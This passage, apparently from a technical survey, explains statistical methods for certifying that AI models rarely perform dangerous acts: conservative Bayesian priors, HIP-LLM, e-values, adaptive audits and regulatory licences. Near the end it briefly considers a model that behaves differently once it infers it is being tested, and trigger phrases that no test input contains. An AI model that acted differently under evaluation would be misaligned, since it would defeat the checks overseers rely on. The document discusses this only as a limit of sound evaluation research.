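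Tests without a failure quickly reduce the worst-case expected failure rate, because they rule out very high rates. An assessor who is 99% sure that the rate is at most 5 in 10,000 has a worst-case expected rate of about 105 in 10,000 before testing and 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 clean trials. But her bound can never fall below 5 in 10,000, because her stated belief allows for no system having a lower rate. To get below that, she has to state a belief about lower rates, such as the belief that the rate may be exactly zero, which Bishop and colleagues consider.

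### Ninety per cent belief in perfection

Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model never performs a dangerous act and has no view about its rate if it does. She then runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no successes. The worst prior puts the other 10% at a single rate z, chosen to make the expected success rate after the test as high as possible:

max over z of [0.1 × z × (1 − z)^1000] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − z)^1000].

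If z is 1%, a clean record is so unlikely that observing one almost eliminates the doubt, and the expected rate is about 0.005 in 100,000. If z is 0.01%, most of the doubt remains, but z is so low that the expected rate is only 0.9 in 100,000. The expected rate is highest when z is about 0.104%. A model with that rate has a 35% chance of completing 1,000 trials without performing the act. A clean record then raises the probability that the model never performs the act from 90% to 96.2%, and the remaining 3.8% at a rate of 0.104% gives an expected rate of 3.9 in 100,000.

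The worst prior depends on the number of trials. After n trials without a failure, it is the prior that places the doubt at a failure rate of roughly 1/n, which is just low enough for failures to go unseen in the test. For 500 such trials, the worst-case expected failure rate is 7.9 in 100,000, twice the rate for 1,000 trials.

An imperfect scorer stopped the imprecise beta model from learning, but this set of priors still works with one because 90% of the weight must stay at zero. If the scorer misses 20% of successes, the bound rises only from 3.9 to 4.9 in 100,000.

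The result depends heavily on that 90%. The table shows the worst case after 1,000 clean trials for weaker beliefs.

| Prior belief that the rate is zero | Where the worst prior puts the rest | Worst-case expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 0.13% | 28 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.21% | 110 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.36% | 260 in 100,000 |
| None | Near 100% | No useful bound |

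A uniform prior gives an expected rate of about 100 in 100,000 after the same record, so the 90% belief lowers the figure by a factor of 25. If that belief is unfounded, the evaluator may report 3.9 in 100,000 for a model whose true rate is 100 in 100,000, since such a model has a 37% chance of producing the clean record.

A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every token some probability, so a rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for the model alone. An assessor could instead say that she is 90% sure the rate is at most one in a million. After 1,000 clean trials, this change raises the bound only from 3.9 to 4.0 in 100,000. It would matter in a much longer test, because the bound could never fall below one in a million.

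### Predicting a long run

The expected rate describes the next trial, but a developer may care more about the chance that the model gets through the next thousand or million uses without performing the act. Bishop and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question is generally not the worst for another, so the assessor has to search again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives the smallest possible probability that software handles a given number of future demands, and notes that this value approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

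With a 90% belief in perfection and 1,000 clean trials, the worst-case probability is 97.4% for another 1,000 clean trials and 90.1% for another million. Before the test, the worst case for any long run was 90%, so the test raised the million-trial figure by only 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the support for that figure comes from the prior, as Littlewood and Strigini argued it must for claims that far exceed the test. Their calculation with a uniform prior gives a 0.1% chance of a million more clean trials after 1,000 clean ones.

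### A belief about a threshold

Self-driving cars sometimes fail, so belief in perfection is unsuitable for them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to records with failures. The assessor gives a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and also gives the lowest rate achievable in practice. The paper proves that the worst prior again has only two points, one at or below ε and one above it.

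In the main example, human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car meets the manufacturer's goal needs 69 million, but an assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

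The same theorem applies to the 1% threshold for a dangerous act. If the goal is a rate of 0.1%, the worst prior for a clean record puts probability θ at exactly 0.1% and the rest just above 1%. The earlier calculation, in which the rate was either 0.1% or 1%, therefore gives the worst case over every prior with that θ.

For a record with one success, the lowest achievable rate matters too, and the table sets it at one in 10,000.

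| Prior belief that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean trials needed for 95% | Worst-case probability of "below 1%", 0 of 500 | Worst-case probability of "below 1%", 1 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 50% | 326 | 98.9% | 59% |
| 10% | 569 | 91% | 14% |

If the lowest achievable rate is one in a million, the figure for 90% belief and one success drops from 93% to 12%. Under the worst prior, a safe model would then be extremely safe, so a single success is strong evidence that the model is not one of the safe ones. Because of this effect, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods in a driving example with 43 deaths. In an example with one death, it requires about 16 times as many miles as the classical method, but only three to four times as many as a uniform prior or Jeffreys's prior. An assessor who wants to tolerate an occasional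 success therefore needs evidence about how low a good model's rate can be.

The method is conservative about everything except the stated belief. An evaluator with 90% belief can certify after 83 clean trials, but a model with a rate of 1% passes that test 43% of the time. The one-sided test needs 299 trials because it limits that probability to 5%. If half the models submitted have a rate of 0.1% and half 1%, then 32% of the models she certifies will be unsafe, although she believes at most 5% are.

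### Who supplies the belief

A statement like "90% sure" is easier to question than a complete prior, because a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind one number. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could defend a belief that a system is perfect by citing its simple functions, simple design and formal verification. They consider this easier than defending a belief that a complex system fails extremely rarely, since experts are poor at estimating very small probabilities.

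No one can verify a frontier model in this way. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues hope to rely on separate safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, but they say that supporting beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want "remains an unsolved problem". The nearest equivalent of such a subsystem for an AI agent would be an access control that makes the dangerous act impossible whatever the model outputs. Evidence about that control could support a strong belief about the whole system, though not about the model's capability.

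Earlier models could also support the prior belief that a model meets its goal. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, someone who starts out ignorant would need eight comparable models, all of which met the goal, to be 90% confident that the next one does. If the goal is a failure rate of zero, no finite test can show that even one of them met it. If the goal is 0.1%, each of the eight needs its own test of about 3,000 trials without a failure. The belief must also come from evidence other than the current model's record, because an evaluator who settles on 90% after seeing that model's clean trials counts them twice.

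The test record must also meet the method's assumptions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the tests must use the same version of the software that the claim covers, which is hard to do for models that developers update every few weeks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses doubts about whether trials are independent.

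In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study records that count failures without describing them. Their example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. A log of the monitor's errors may not distinguish unnecessary braking from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that even a cautious reading of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The monitor's decisions are also hard to judge, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Developers who use classifiers to block dangerous requests face the same two problems.

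### Operational profiles and HIP-LLM

Conservative Bayesian inference treats all trials alike. HIP-LLM, the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, divides them by type of task, and so makes the evaluator say how often people will use the model for each type. This is the operational profile. They define reliability as the probability that the model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. (A failure in their experiments is a wrong answer, not a dangerous act.)

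Tasks fall into subdomains, such as basic Python problems, which belong to larger domains, such as coding. If θ_ij is the probability that the model succeeds on a task from subdomain j of domain i, the overall probability is

p = Σ W_i × Σ Ω_ij × θ_ij,

where W_i is the share of use that falls in domain i and Ω_ij is the share of that domain's use that falls in subdomain j. If tasks are independent draws from the profile, the probability of completing n in a row is p^n.

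The priors form a hierarchy, as in HiBayES. Within a domain, the success probabilities of the subdomains come from a shared beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν, so results in Python also change the estimate for data science. Domains are independent. The evaluator does not know μ or ν, so each gets its own prior, called a hyperprior. The hyperprior for μ is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the one for ν is a gamma distribution with parameters c and d. In HIP-LLM, the evaluator gives a range for each of these four parameters, instead of a single value as in HiBayES.

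Each combination of a, b, c and d produces one posterior distribution. The posterior envelope gives, for each value t, the lowest and highest posterior probability that the model's true success probability is at most t. When the envelope is narrow, the choice among the evaluator's priors makes little difference.

Ranges for a, b, c and d are hard to choose. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an assessor who expects a success probability between 80% and 90%, with about as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would provide. They translate this into ranges of 8 to 18 for a, 2 to 4 for b and 3 to 10 for c, with d fixed at 0.1. The mean of μ is a/(a + b), which is 80% for a = 8 and b = 2 and 90% for a = 18 and b = 2. But the ranges also allow a = 8 with b = 4, which gives a mean of 67%, so the set of priors is wider than the assessor's belief.

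### Results on four models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding and two reading benchmarks. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The table shows the share of tasks each model got right on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (basic Python) | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
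| DS-1000 (data science) | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

They had no data on real use, so they set the profile in proportion to the size of each benchmark, which gives 85% of the weight to reading and 15% to coding. They say this is a stand-in. Under that profile, they report expected success probabilities of roughly 80% to 87% for one task, with Sonnet 4.5 highest and GPT-4o second. The chance of a run without failure falls quickly as the run gets longer. Sonnet 4.5's raw scores give an 81% chance of success on one task and a 12% chance of ten successes in a row. The envelopes are narrow for a single task, widen for runs of up to about six tasks, and narrow again as every model's chance of success approaches zero.

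The ranking is doubtful because it conflicts with the scores in the table. Weighting GPT-4o's scores by the stated profile gives 68%, well below the other three models. GPT-4o also has the lowest RACE-H score of the four, although the discussion places it second there.

The envelopes may also be too narrow. HIP-LLM has no theorem that identifies the worst combination of a, b, c and d, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues sampled 160 combinations for each domain and used at most 512 of the 25,600 possible pairings. The lowest sampled value may be higher than the true lower bound. That matters little for comparing benchmark scores, but a worst-case safety claim depends on the true lower bound.

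### Comparison with single priors and error bars

To compare HIP-LLM with other methods, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a known success probability of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct profile, HiBayES gave a median estimate of 57.5% and a 90% interval from 54.6% to 60.1%. HIP-LLM gave medians from 57.4% to 58.2%, and its widest interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. Allowing for many priors therefore widened the interval by about one percentage point.

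With 19,000 tasks, the methods mostly agreed, as expected when there is enough data to outweigh the prior. However, two of the HIP-LLM results in that experiment must contain a mistake. A median must lie within its own 90% interval, but with the correct profile, for example, the reported medians are about 58% and the interval begins at 58.3%.

These simulations provide little evidence about rare dangerous acts. They use a success probability near 60%, so both outcomes appear every few trials and reasonable priors soon give similar estimates. The choice of prior matters most when the record contains at most one success at the dangerous act, a case the simulations did not test.

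The other comparison is with Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a report from Anthropic. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe it, Miller uses the central limit theorem to put confidence intervals around benchmark scores, and widens them when questions come in related groups. This needs no prior, which is an advantage for ordinary benchmarks. But the usual formula estimates the margin of error from the variation in the results, so the margin is zero when every result is the same. After 500 trials without a success, the interval runs from 0 to 0, whereas the exact 95% upper bound is 0.6%. Miller's method also implicitly treats the benchmark as the operational profile.

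### When the profile is wrong

The benchmark scores show how much the profile can affect reliability. If 10% of reading tasks resemble RACE-H and the rest resemble BoolQ, GPT-4o's scores imply an 87% chance of success on one task and a 26% chance of ten successes in a row. If 90% resemble RACE-H, these chances fall to 59% and 0.5%. Sonnet 4.5 does about equally well on both benchmarks, so its chance of success on one task falls only from 89% to 85%.

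A wrong profile can also put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a model performs a dangerous act in 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests about network security. If security makes up 1% of use, the overall rate is 0.15%. If it makes up 20%, the rate is 1.08%, which is above the threshold. No range of hyperpriors covers this error, because it concerns how people use the model, not how the model behaves. HIP-LLM lets the evaluator put a distribution on the profile's weights, which helps if she knows roughly how use may vary. If an attacker might send only security requests, she needs a separate claim for that subdomain.

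Even a correct average profile can give the wrong probability for a run of successes. The formula p^n assumes that each task is drawn independently from the whole profile, but many people use a model for one kind of work. Suppose half of GPT-4o's users ask only questions like those in BoolQ and half ask only questions like those in RACE-H. The formula gives a 4% chance of ten successes in a row, but the actual average across users is 19%, because the first group gets ten in a row 39% of the time and the second almost never does.

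### Why long agent tasks fall outside

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict HIP-LLM to tasks that start in a fresh session. An agent that works for hours keeps its notes, files and earlier mistakes, so each step depends on those before it, and the average failure rate no longer determines the chance of a run with no failures. Suppose each run has 100 steps and 1% of all steps fail. If steps are independent, 37% of runs have no failures. If one run in 100 fails at the first step and every step after it, while the other runs never fail, 99% of runs have no failures. If every run has exactly one failure, the share of runs with no failures is 0%.

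They did examine the effect of memory by asking a model 300 BoolQ questions in a single session. They represented stronger dependence by raising the assumed accuracy from 91.5% to 94% and 94.5%, and found that the envelopes shifted smoothly. But this tests a change in the average, and the three kinds of run above all have the same average.

So far, few published studies apply these methods to agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) takes a hierarchical approach to agents. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest treating a whole interaction as the unit of analysis and modelling the hidden states that link its steps. Counting each session as one trial would make independence easier to defend, but it would leave far fewer trials.

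## Tests that hold for every distribution in a set

An evaluator with no defensible prior over a model's success rate p can still test the hypothesis that p is at least 1%. The one-sided test needs no prior, but the evaluator must fix the number of trials in advance. E-values also need no prior over the unsafe rates, and some of them let the evaluator stop, extend or hand over the test at any point.

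An e-value for a hypothesis is a score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis, according to Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*. For a set H of distributions, the condition on the score E is

E_P[E] ≤ 1 for every P in H.

A large score is evidence against the hypothesis. If some unsafe distribution gave a score of 20 or more over 5% of the time, those outcomes alone would push the expected score above the limit of 1. An evaluator who certifies only at a score of 20 or more therefore has a false-certification rate of at most 5%.

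### Betting against the unsafe hypothesis

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such scores as a gambler's wealth. Before each trial, she can buy tickets for $1 each. She chooses what a ticket pays for each result, but its expected payoff must be at most $1 under every distribution in the hypothesis. She starts with $1 and bets all her money on each trial, so her wealth is the product of the payoffs so far. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average.

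To bet against "p is at least 1%", the evaluator picks a rate q below 1% and buys tickets that pay

(1 − q) / 0.99 after a clean trial, and q / 0.01 after a success.

Each payoff is the probability of the result at rate q divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the expected payoff is (1 − q) + q = 1. The expected payoff falls as the true rate rises, because a success has a smaller payoff than a clean trial. With q = 0.2%, for example, it is 0.992 at a true rate of 2% and 0.927 at 10%. The 5% limit therefore holds for every rate in the unsafe range, even though the payoffs are calculated using only the lowest, 1%.

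A bet on a rate of zero multiplies the score by 1/0.99 for each clean trial and reaches 20 after 299 of them, the same number as in the one-sided test. But a single success reduces the score to zero permanently. With a bet on 0.2%, the score grows more slowly and needs 373 clean trials to reach 20. One success cuts that score to a fifth, which raises the number of clean trials needed to 573 in total.

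| Bet | Clean trials to reach 20 | Clean trials to reach 20 after one early success | Score, 0 of 500 | Score, 1 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 299 | Never | 152 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 373 | 573 | 56 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 733 | 12 | 6.2 |
| Half the money on zero, half on 0.2% | 326 | 659 | 104 | 5.5 |

The bet affects how quickly a safe model passes, and whether it passes at all, but not the limit on false certificates. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a bet on 0.1% takes about 445 trials on average to reach 20, and a bet on 0.2% takes about 466. The bet on 0.1% is the same as the sequential probability ratio test. For a model with a true rate of 0.5%, a bet on 0.2% has no upward trend and may never reach 20, while a bet on 0.5% reaches 20 after about 1,900 trials on average.

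An evaluator who is unsure which rate to bet on can divide her money among several, as in the last row. Ramdas and colleagues stress that this division need not express anyone's beliefs, although it looks like a prior. She can also change her bet during the test, provided each bet depends only on earlier results. She must not calculate the scores for several bets after seeing the record and then report the largest.

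A low score is not evidence that the model is unsafe. A bet on a success rate of zero scores 0 after one success in 500 trials, although that record is 11 times as likely at a rate of 0.2% as at 1%. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a gambler who always buys tickets that pay exactly $1, so her score stays at 1 however wrong the hypothesis is.

### Stopping at any time

A running score is called an e-process if its expected value when the evaluator stops is at most 1, for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far. The gambler's wealth is an e-process because every ticket is at best a fair bet given the earlier results. Computing a separate e-value for each number of trials does not guarantee an e-process, because the evaluator could stop when the current e-value happens to be large.

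Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, says that if the hypothesis is true, then

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits as soon as she has $20. Her expected wealth when she quits is at most $1, since no stopping rule can make these bets profitable on average. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, her expected wealth would be more than $1. The 5% limit applies to the whole sequence of trials, so she can check whether the score has reached 20 after each one without raising her chance of error above 5%.

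An evaluator who recalculates the one-sided test after every trial, with no limit on the number of trials, will eventually certify a model whose rate is exactly 1%. The temptation to check early is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

Suppose an evaluator bets on 0.2%, certifies a model after 373 clean trials, and then sees one success, on trial 400. Her false-certification rate is still at most 5%, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the score ever reaches 20, even if it later falls. If she had looked only after 500 trials, she would have found a score of 11 and issued no certificate.

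Different organisations can also combine their results by multiplying their scores. If a developer bets on 0.2% and runs 200 clean trials, its score is 5. If an outside institute finds this promising and runs 200 more clean trials, the product is 25, which is enough for a certificate. Chugg and colleagues point out that ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when the decision to run a second study depends on the first. Multiplication requires the second score to be a fair bet given the first record. If the two sets of trials may depend on each other in unknown ways, the evaluator can average the scores instead, which here gives only 5.

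Being able to stop at any time makes the evaluator's bounds looser than those for a fixed number of trials. *Regularized e-processes* (2024) explains how to get a bound from e-processes by testing every possible threshold and keeping the rates that cannot be rejected. If the evaluator bets that the true rate is one fifth of each threshold, her 95% bound after 500 trials is 0.75% instead of 0.60% for a clean record, and 1.15% instead of 0.95% for one success. With one success, she therefore no longer meets the 1% threshold.

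She can recover some of the loss by committing to a maximum number of trials. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a fixed horizon permits a lower threshold than 1/α. With a bet on 0.2% and at most 500 trials, she can certify at a score of 11.1 instead of 20. That takes 300 clean trials instead of 373. A model with a rate of 1% passes 4.9% of the time. She may still stop early, but the guarantee may fail if she continues past 500 trials.

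The evaluator can choose the confidence level after seeing the score, though the guarantee then changes. With a score of 56, she could report 98% confidence even if she had planned for 95%. Suppose a false certificate issued at level α carries a loss of 1/α, so that the loss from a false claim of 99% confidence is five times that from a false claim of 95%. If she always certifies at a level her score supports, the expected loss is at most 1 for every unsafe model.

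### Every prior on the unsafe side

The gambler's bets have a direct connection to credal sets. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, describe gambles that have no expected gain under any member of a credal set. Subtracting the $1 price of a ticket from an e-value gives exactly such a gamble. (They use these bets to design licences for AI providers.)

The expected score under a weighted average of two distributions is the weighted average of their expected scores. A score that is valid for every unsafe rate is therefore also valid for a model whose rate is drawn from the unsafe range with any weights, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a prior over unsafe rates.

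A Bayes factor generally lacks this guarantee. With the evenly spread weights that gave the clean record a Bayes factor of 15,000, the expected Bayes factor for a model with a rate of exactly 1% is at least 99 (15,000 times its 0.66% chance of a clean record), but the guarantee allows at most 1. Chugg and colleagues explain that, under regularity conditions, one choice of weights on the tested hypothesis turns the Bayes factor into an e-value. Here that choice puts all the weight for unsafe rates at exactly 1%. The evaluator may still use any weights for safe rates, and with even weights the clean record has an e-value of 30.

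Averages also limit what a gambler can do when she must use the same ticket against every unsafe distribution. Suppose a model counts as unsafe if it leaks passwords in at least 1% of trials or deletes files in at least 1%. One unsafe model leaks in 1% of trials and never deletes, and another deletes in 1% and never leaks. A third model does each in 0.5% of trials, so it is safe by this rule. But its results on any single trial have the same distribution as an even mixture of the other two. A ticket with no expected gain against either unsafe model therefore has no expected gain against the third.

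The solution is to play two games at once, one against "leaks in at least 1%" and one against "deletes in at least 1%", and report the smaller score. An unsafe model makes at least one of the games unprofitable, so the smaller score is valid. Both scores can grow for the third model. Ramdas and colleagues describe the general method, in which the gambler plays many games in parallel and reports only her lowest score. *Betting on Bets* (2026) notes that for some set-valued hypotheses, no useful round-by-round bet exists, but a useful e-process may exist.

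### What the score says about one model

A Bayesian may object that this error rate is not the probability that the model being tested is unsafe. For example, if 90% of the models submitted perform the dangerous act at a rate of exactly 1% and the rest never perform it, about 31% of the models that pass a bet on zero are unsafe.

The objection is correct, but a regulator may want a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the developer, especially when the developer would otherwise supply the prior.

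The score is also useful to someone who has a prior. After 500 clean trials, the bet on 0.2% has a score of 56, so the record is at least 56 times as probable at a rate of 0.2% as under any weighting of the unsafe rates. A reader who gave a 10% probability to a rate of 0.2% and the other 90% to unsafe rates should now be at least 86% sure that the model is below the threshold. She needs a prior probability for the safe rate, but she doesn't need to specify how the rest is divided among the unsafe rates.

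Chugg and colleagues acknowledge another weakness: the same record can have several valid scores. The clean record above scores 152, 56 or 12, depending on the bet. P-values and Bayes factors also involve choices, but statisticians agree less about what makes an e-value best than about what makes a p-value best. In certification, the evaluator can solve much of this problem by publishing the bet before the first trial.

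### Audits that search for failures

The evaluator in the running example draws every trial by the same procedure. Real testers often look at what went wrong, try similar inputs and stop when time runs out. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what this kind of audit can establish.

They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of use and on which the system's average score is below a target q. At each step the auditor picks a group in the light of earlier results, draws an input from it at random and scores the response. Zhou and colleagues then test two hypotheses:

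- The model's null says that the system has no failure mode. Rejecting it means the auditor has shown that the system is not robust.
- The auditor's null says that, from some point within a budget of m trials, every group the auditor picks will be a failure mode. Rejecting it means the system has passed this audit.

At most one of the two is true, and sometimes neither is. A system with a failure mode that the auditor's strategy never settles on is not robust, but it can still correctly pass the audit.

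Passing certifies robustness only under a further condition, which Zhou and colleagues call asymptotic consistency. This condition requires that, whenever a failure mode exists, the average score of the groups the auditor picks converges to a value below q. They prove that the two nulls then become exact opposites as m grows without limit. An auditor can meet the condition by sampling at random and using a learning method that eventually predicts the score for every input. But the theorem does not give the size of m needed for a particular system, and an auditor cannot check consistency from a finite record.

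The paper also proves that no valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before trial m, because until then an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can produce the same results as one who never will. The test therefore starts at trial m.

Each null has its own e-process. The auditor tests the model's null by betting that the system's accuracy is below q, and her own null by betting that it is above q. She stops when either e-process reaches 20. Because at most one null is true, the chance of any false conclusion is at most 5%, without a correction for running two tests.

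Zhou and colleagues compare four ways of betting against the model's null hypothesis. The simplest uses a fixed accuracy below q. An adaptive version estimates the accuracy from earlier trials, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it. The other two divide the stake among possible starting points, because an auditor may need many trials to find a weak group.

The first experiment simulated whether a system answered each of 448 graduate-level science questions correctly. The target was 85% accuracy, with ε at 5%, m at 40 and a maximum of 250 trials. In the versions with a failure mode, accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst to 60–77% in the mildest. The adaptive auditor retrained a set of small neural networks after each answer to predict where the system would fail.

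In 100 simulated audits per setting, the adaptive auditor found failure modes much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. The method that combined estimated accuracies with several starting points did best. An auditor given the failure's location in advance needed only 15 to 25 trials. No method reported a failure mode when there was none. A hundred audits without a false report give a 95% upper bound of 3.0% on the false-report rate, consistent with the guarantee of at most 5%.

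The fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. This was not a statistical error, since those auditors had not found it, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It covered 81 notes and 28 categories, or 2,268 comparisons with human annotations. Overall agreement was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the target of 83%. In 40 audits of up to 400 trials each, the same method again did best among the adaptive methods. Its auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency.

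The clinical data cannot show whether the method avoids false alarms, because a failure mode was bound to exist. The definition lets any set of inputs count as a group, so when each answer is fixed, the inputs answered wrongly form a group with an accuracy of zero. They made up 12% of the data, well above the 5% minimum. At a target of 85%, a system with fixed answers has a failure mode whenever it is wrong on more than 0.75% of all inputs.

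The sample sizes are small partly because the target is low. A bet on perfect accuracy against a target of 85% reaches 20 after 19 correct answers, while the same bet against 99% takes 299. If the score records whether the model avoided a dangerous act and q is 99%, the auditor's bet on 99.8% is the same as the earlier bet on 0.2%. A model then needs 373 clean trials from trial m onwards to pass.

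The auditor's null hypothesis is that every group she picks from trial m onwards is below the target, so rejecting it shows only that at least one of those groups met the target. To conclude that the system has no failure mode, she must also assume that her strategy would have found one if it existed.

### Inputs that nobody tries

E-values, like Bayes factors, provide no evidence about how a model responds to a secret phrase that no test input contains, because they depend only on trials that were run. Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false conclusion when the evaluator stops at a favorable result, but it does not correct for testing the wrong inputs.

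An adaptive search helps if earlier results point towards the failure, as they did in the clinical notes. If a phrase causes the failure only when complete, testing parts of it doesn't help the search find the rest. Such a phrase also falls outside the definition of a failure mode if it occurs in one request in 10,000 and ε is 5%. Even a group that makes up 5% of use has a 13% chance of not appearing in 40 random trials.

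Auditors who write their own test inputs may not know how common those inputs are in real use. Zhou and colleagues recommend describing the result as a finding about the process that generated the inputs. A failure found this way is real, but its rate in deployment may be below ε, and a pass covers only the process's approximation of how people use the system.

Evaluators also cannot detect behaviour that appears only outside tests. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. The model's safety then affects the results only through that strategy, so the results can reveal no more about safety than the strategy itself would, however many trials the evaluator combines.

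## Evidence rules when developers act strategically

A test with a 5% false-certification rate passes at most one in 20 of the unsafe models that developers submit, but it does not limit how many they submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show how this number depends on what approval is worth. In their example, a clinical trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones win approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million on a trial, so it does not run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

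AI developers are in a similar position. They know more about their models than a regulator does, and they choose which model to submit, if any.

### Fees and licences

Singh and colleagues ask when a regulator can design a test that keeps every non-compliant provider out of the market and brings every compliant one in. In their set-up, testing a model produces evidence Z, such as a scored result, drawn from a distribution P. The provider knows P, but the regulator sees only Z.

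1. The regulator sets an entry fee C and publishes a menu of licences. A licence π states the most a provider may earn for each possible test result, from zero up to a cap R that exceeds the fee.
2. The provider either picks a licence and pays the fee, or stays out.
3. The regulator runs the test, and the provider may earn up to π(Z).

Providers enter if they expect to earn more than the fee. The regulator's aim therefore requires

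E_P[π(Z)] ≤ C for every licence and every non-compliant P,

and, for every compliant P, at least one licence with E_P[π(Z)] > C. As Bates and colleagues showed, the first condition makes π/C an e-value for the hypothesis that the provider is non-compliant.

For the 1% threshold, the earlier bet on a rate of zero can serve as the licence. It pays about 152 times the fee after 500 clean trials and nothing otherwise. A provider whose model has a success rate of exactly 1% expects only to break even, and the theory assumes that such a provider stays out. If the rate is 0.1%, the provider expects to earn 92 times the fee.

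More generally, a pass-or-fail test deters unsafe providers only if its false-certification rate is at most C/R, so the test has to be longer when a pass is worth more.

| Value of a pass, in entry fees | Highest false-certification rate that deters | Clean trials needed at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 299 |
| 100 | 1% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 688 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 917 |

The fee also discourages repeated attempts. A developer who can resubmit an unsafe model for free will eventually pass a 5% test. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, this takes 20 attempts on average. If each attempt costs one fee and a pass is worth 20 fees, the developer spends as much on average as the pass is worth.

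Licences can also pay out in stages. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, let the provider stop the test whenever it likes. They show that a contract with a single payment at the end deters every unsafe provider exactly when the payment divided by the fee is an e-process. A contract that pays r_j when the score first reaches a_j also deters them if the ratios r_j/a_j sum to at most the fee. With a fee of $10 million, for example, the regulator could allow $100 million of sales at a score of 20 and a further $500 million at a score of 100. With the earlier bet on a rate of 0.2%, a provider would reach these scores after 373 and 573 clean trials.

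### The convexity condition

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu with the desired effect exists if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed, convex set, called a credal set.

The set must have this form because every menu keeps out a closed, convex set of evidence distributions. The providers who stay out are those who expect at most C from every licence. If two evidence distributions meet this condition, so does any mixture of them, because the expected payment under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected payments under its parts. Limits of such distributions also meet it, since expected payments that never exceed C cannot converge to a number above C. So if a menu keeps out all the non-compliant providers and nobody else, the non-compliant set must be closed and convex.

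For the other direction, suppose the non-compliant set is closed and convex, and take a compliant distribution Q. By the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, the regulator can score test results so that the average score under Q is higher than under any non-compliant distribution, by some fixed gap. The regulator then rescales the scores to lie between 0 and R and shifts them so that the highest non-compliant average equals C. The resulting licence is worth more than C to the provider with distribution Q and at most C to every non-compliant provider. The full menu contains one such licence for each compliant distribution. The gap may be tiny, so compliant providers are not guaranteed a worthwhile profit.

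Convexity is the new requirement, but Genin and Kelly's condition for verifying a claim already required the compliant set to be open, or equivalently, the non-compliant set to be closed.

Many rules set a threshold τ on some metric r and accept a provider if r(P) is above τ. Singh and colleagues show that these rules can work at every threshold exactly when r has two features:

- It is quasi-convex, meaning that a mixture never has a higher value than the better of its parts.
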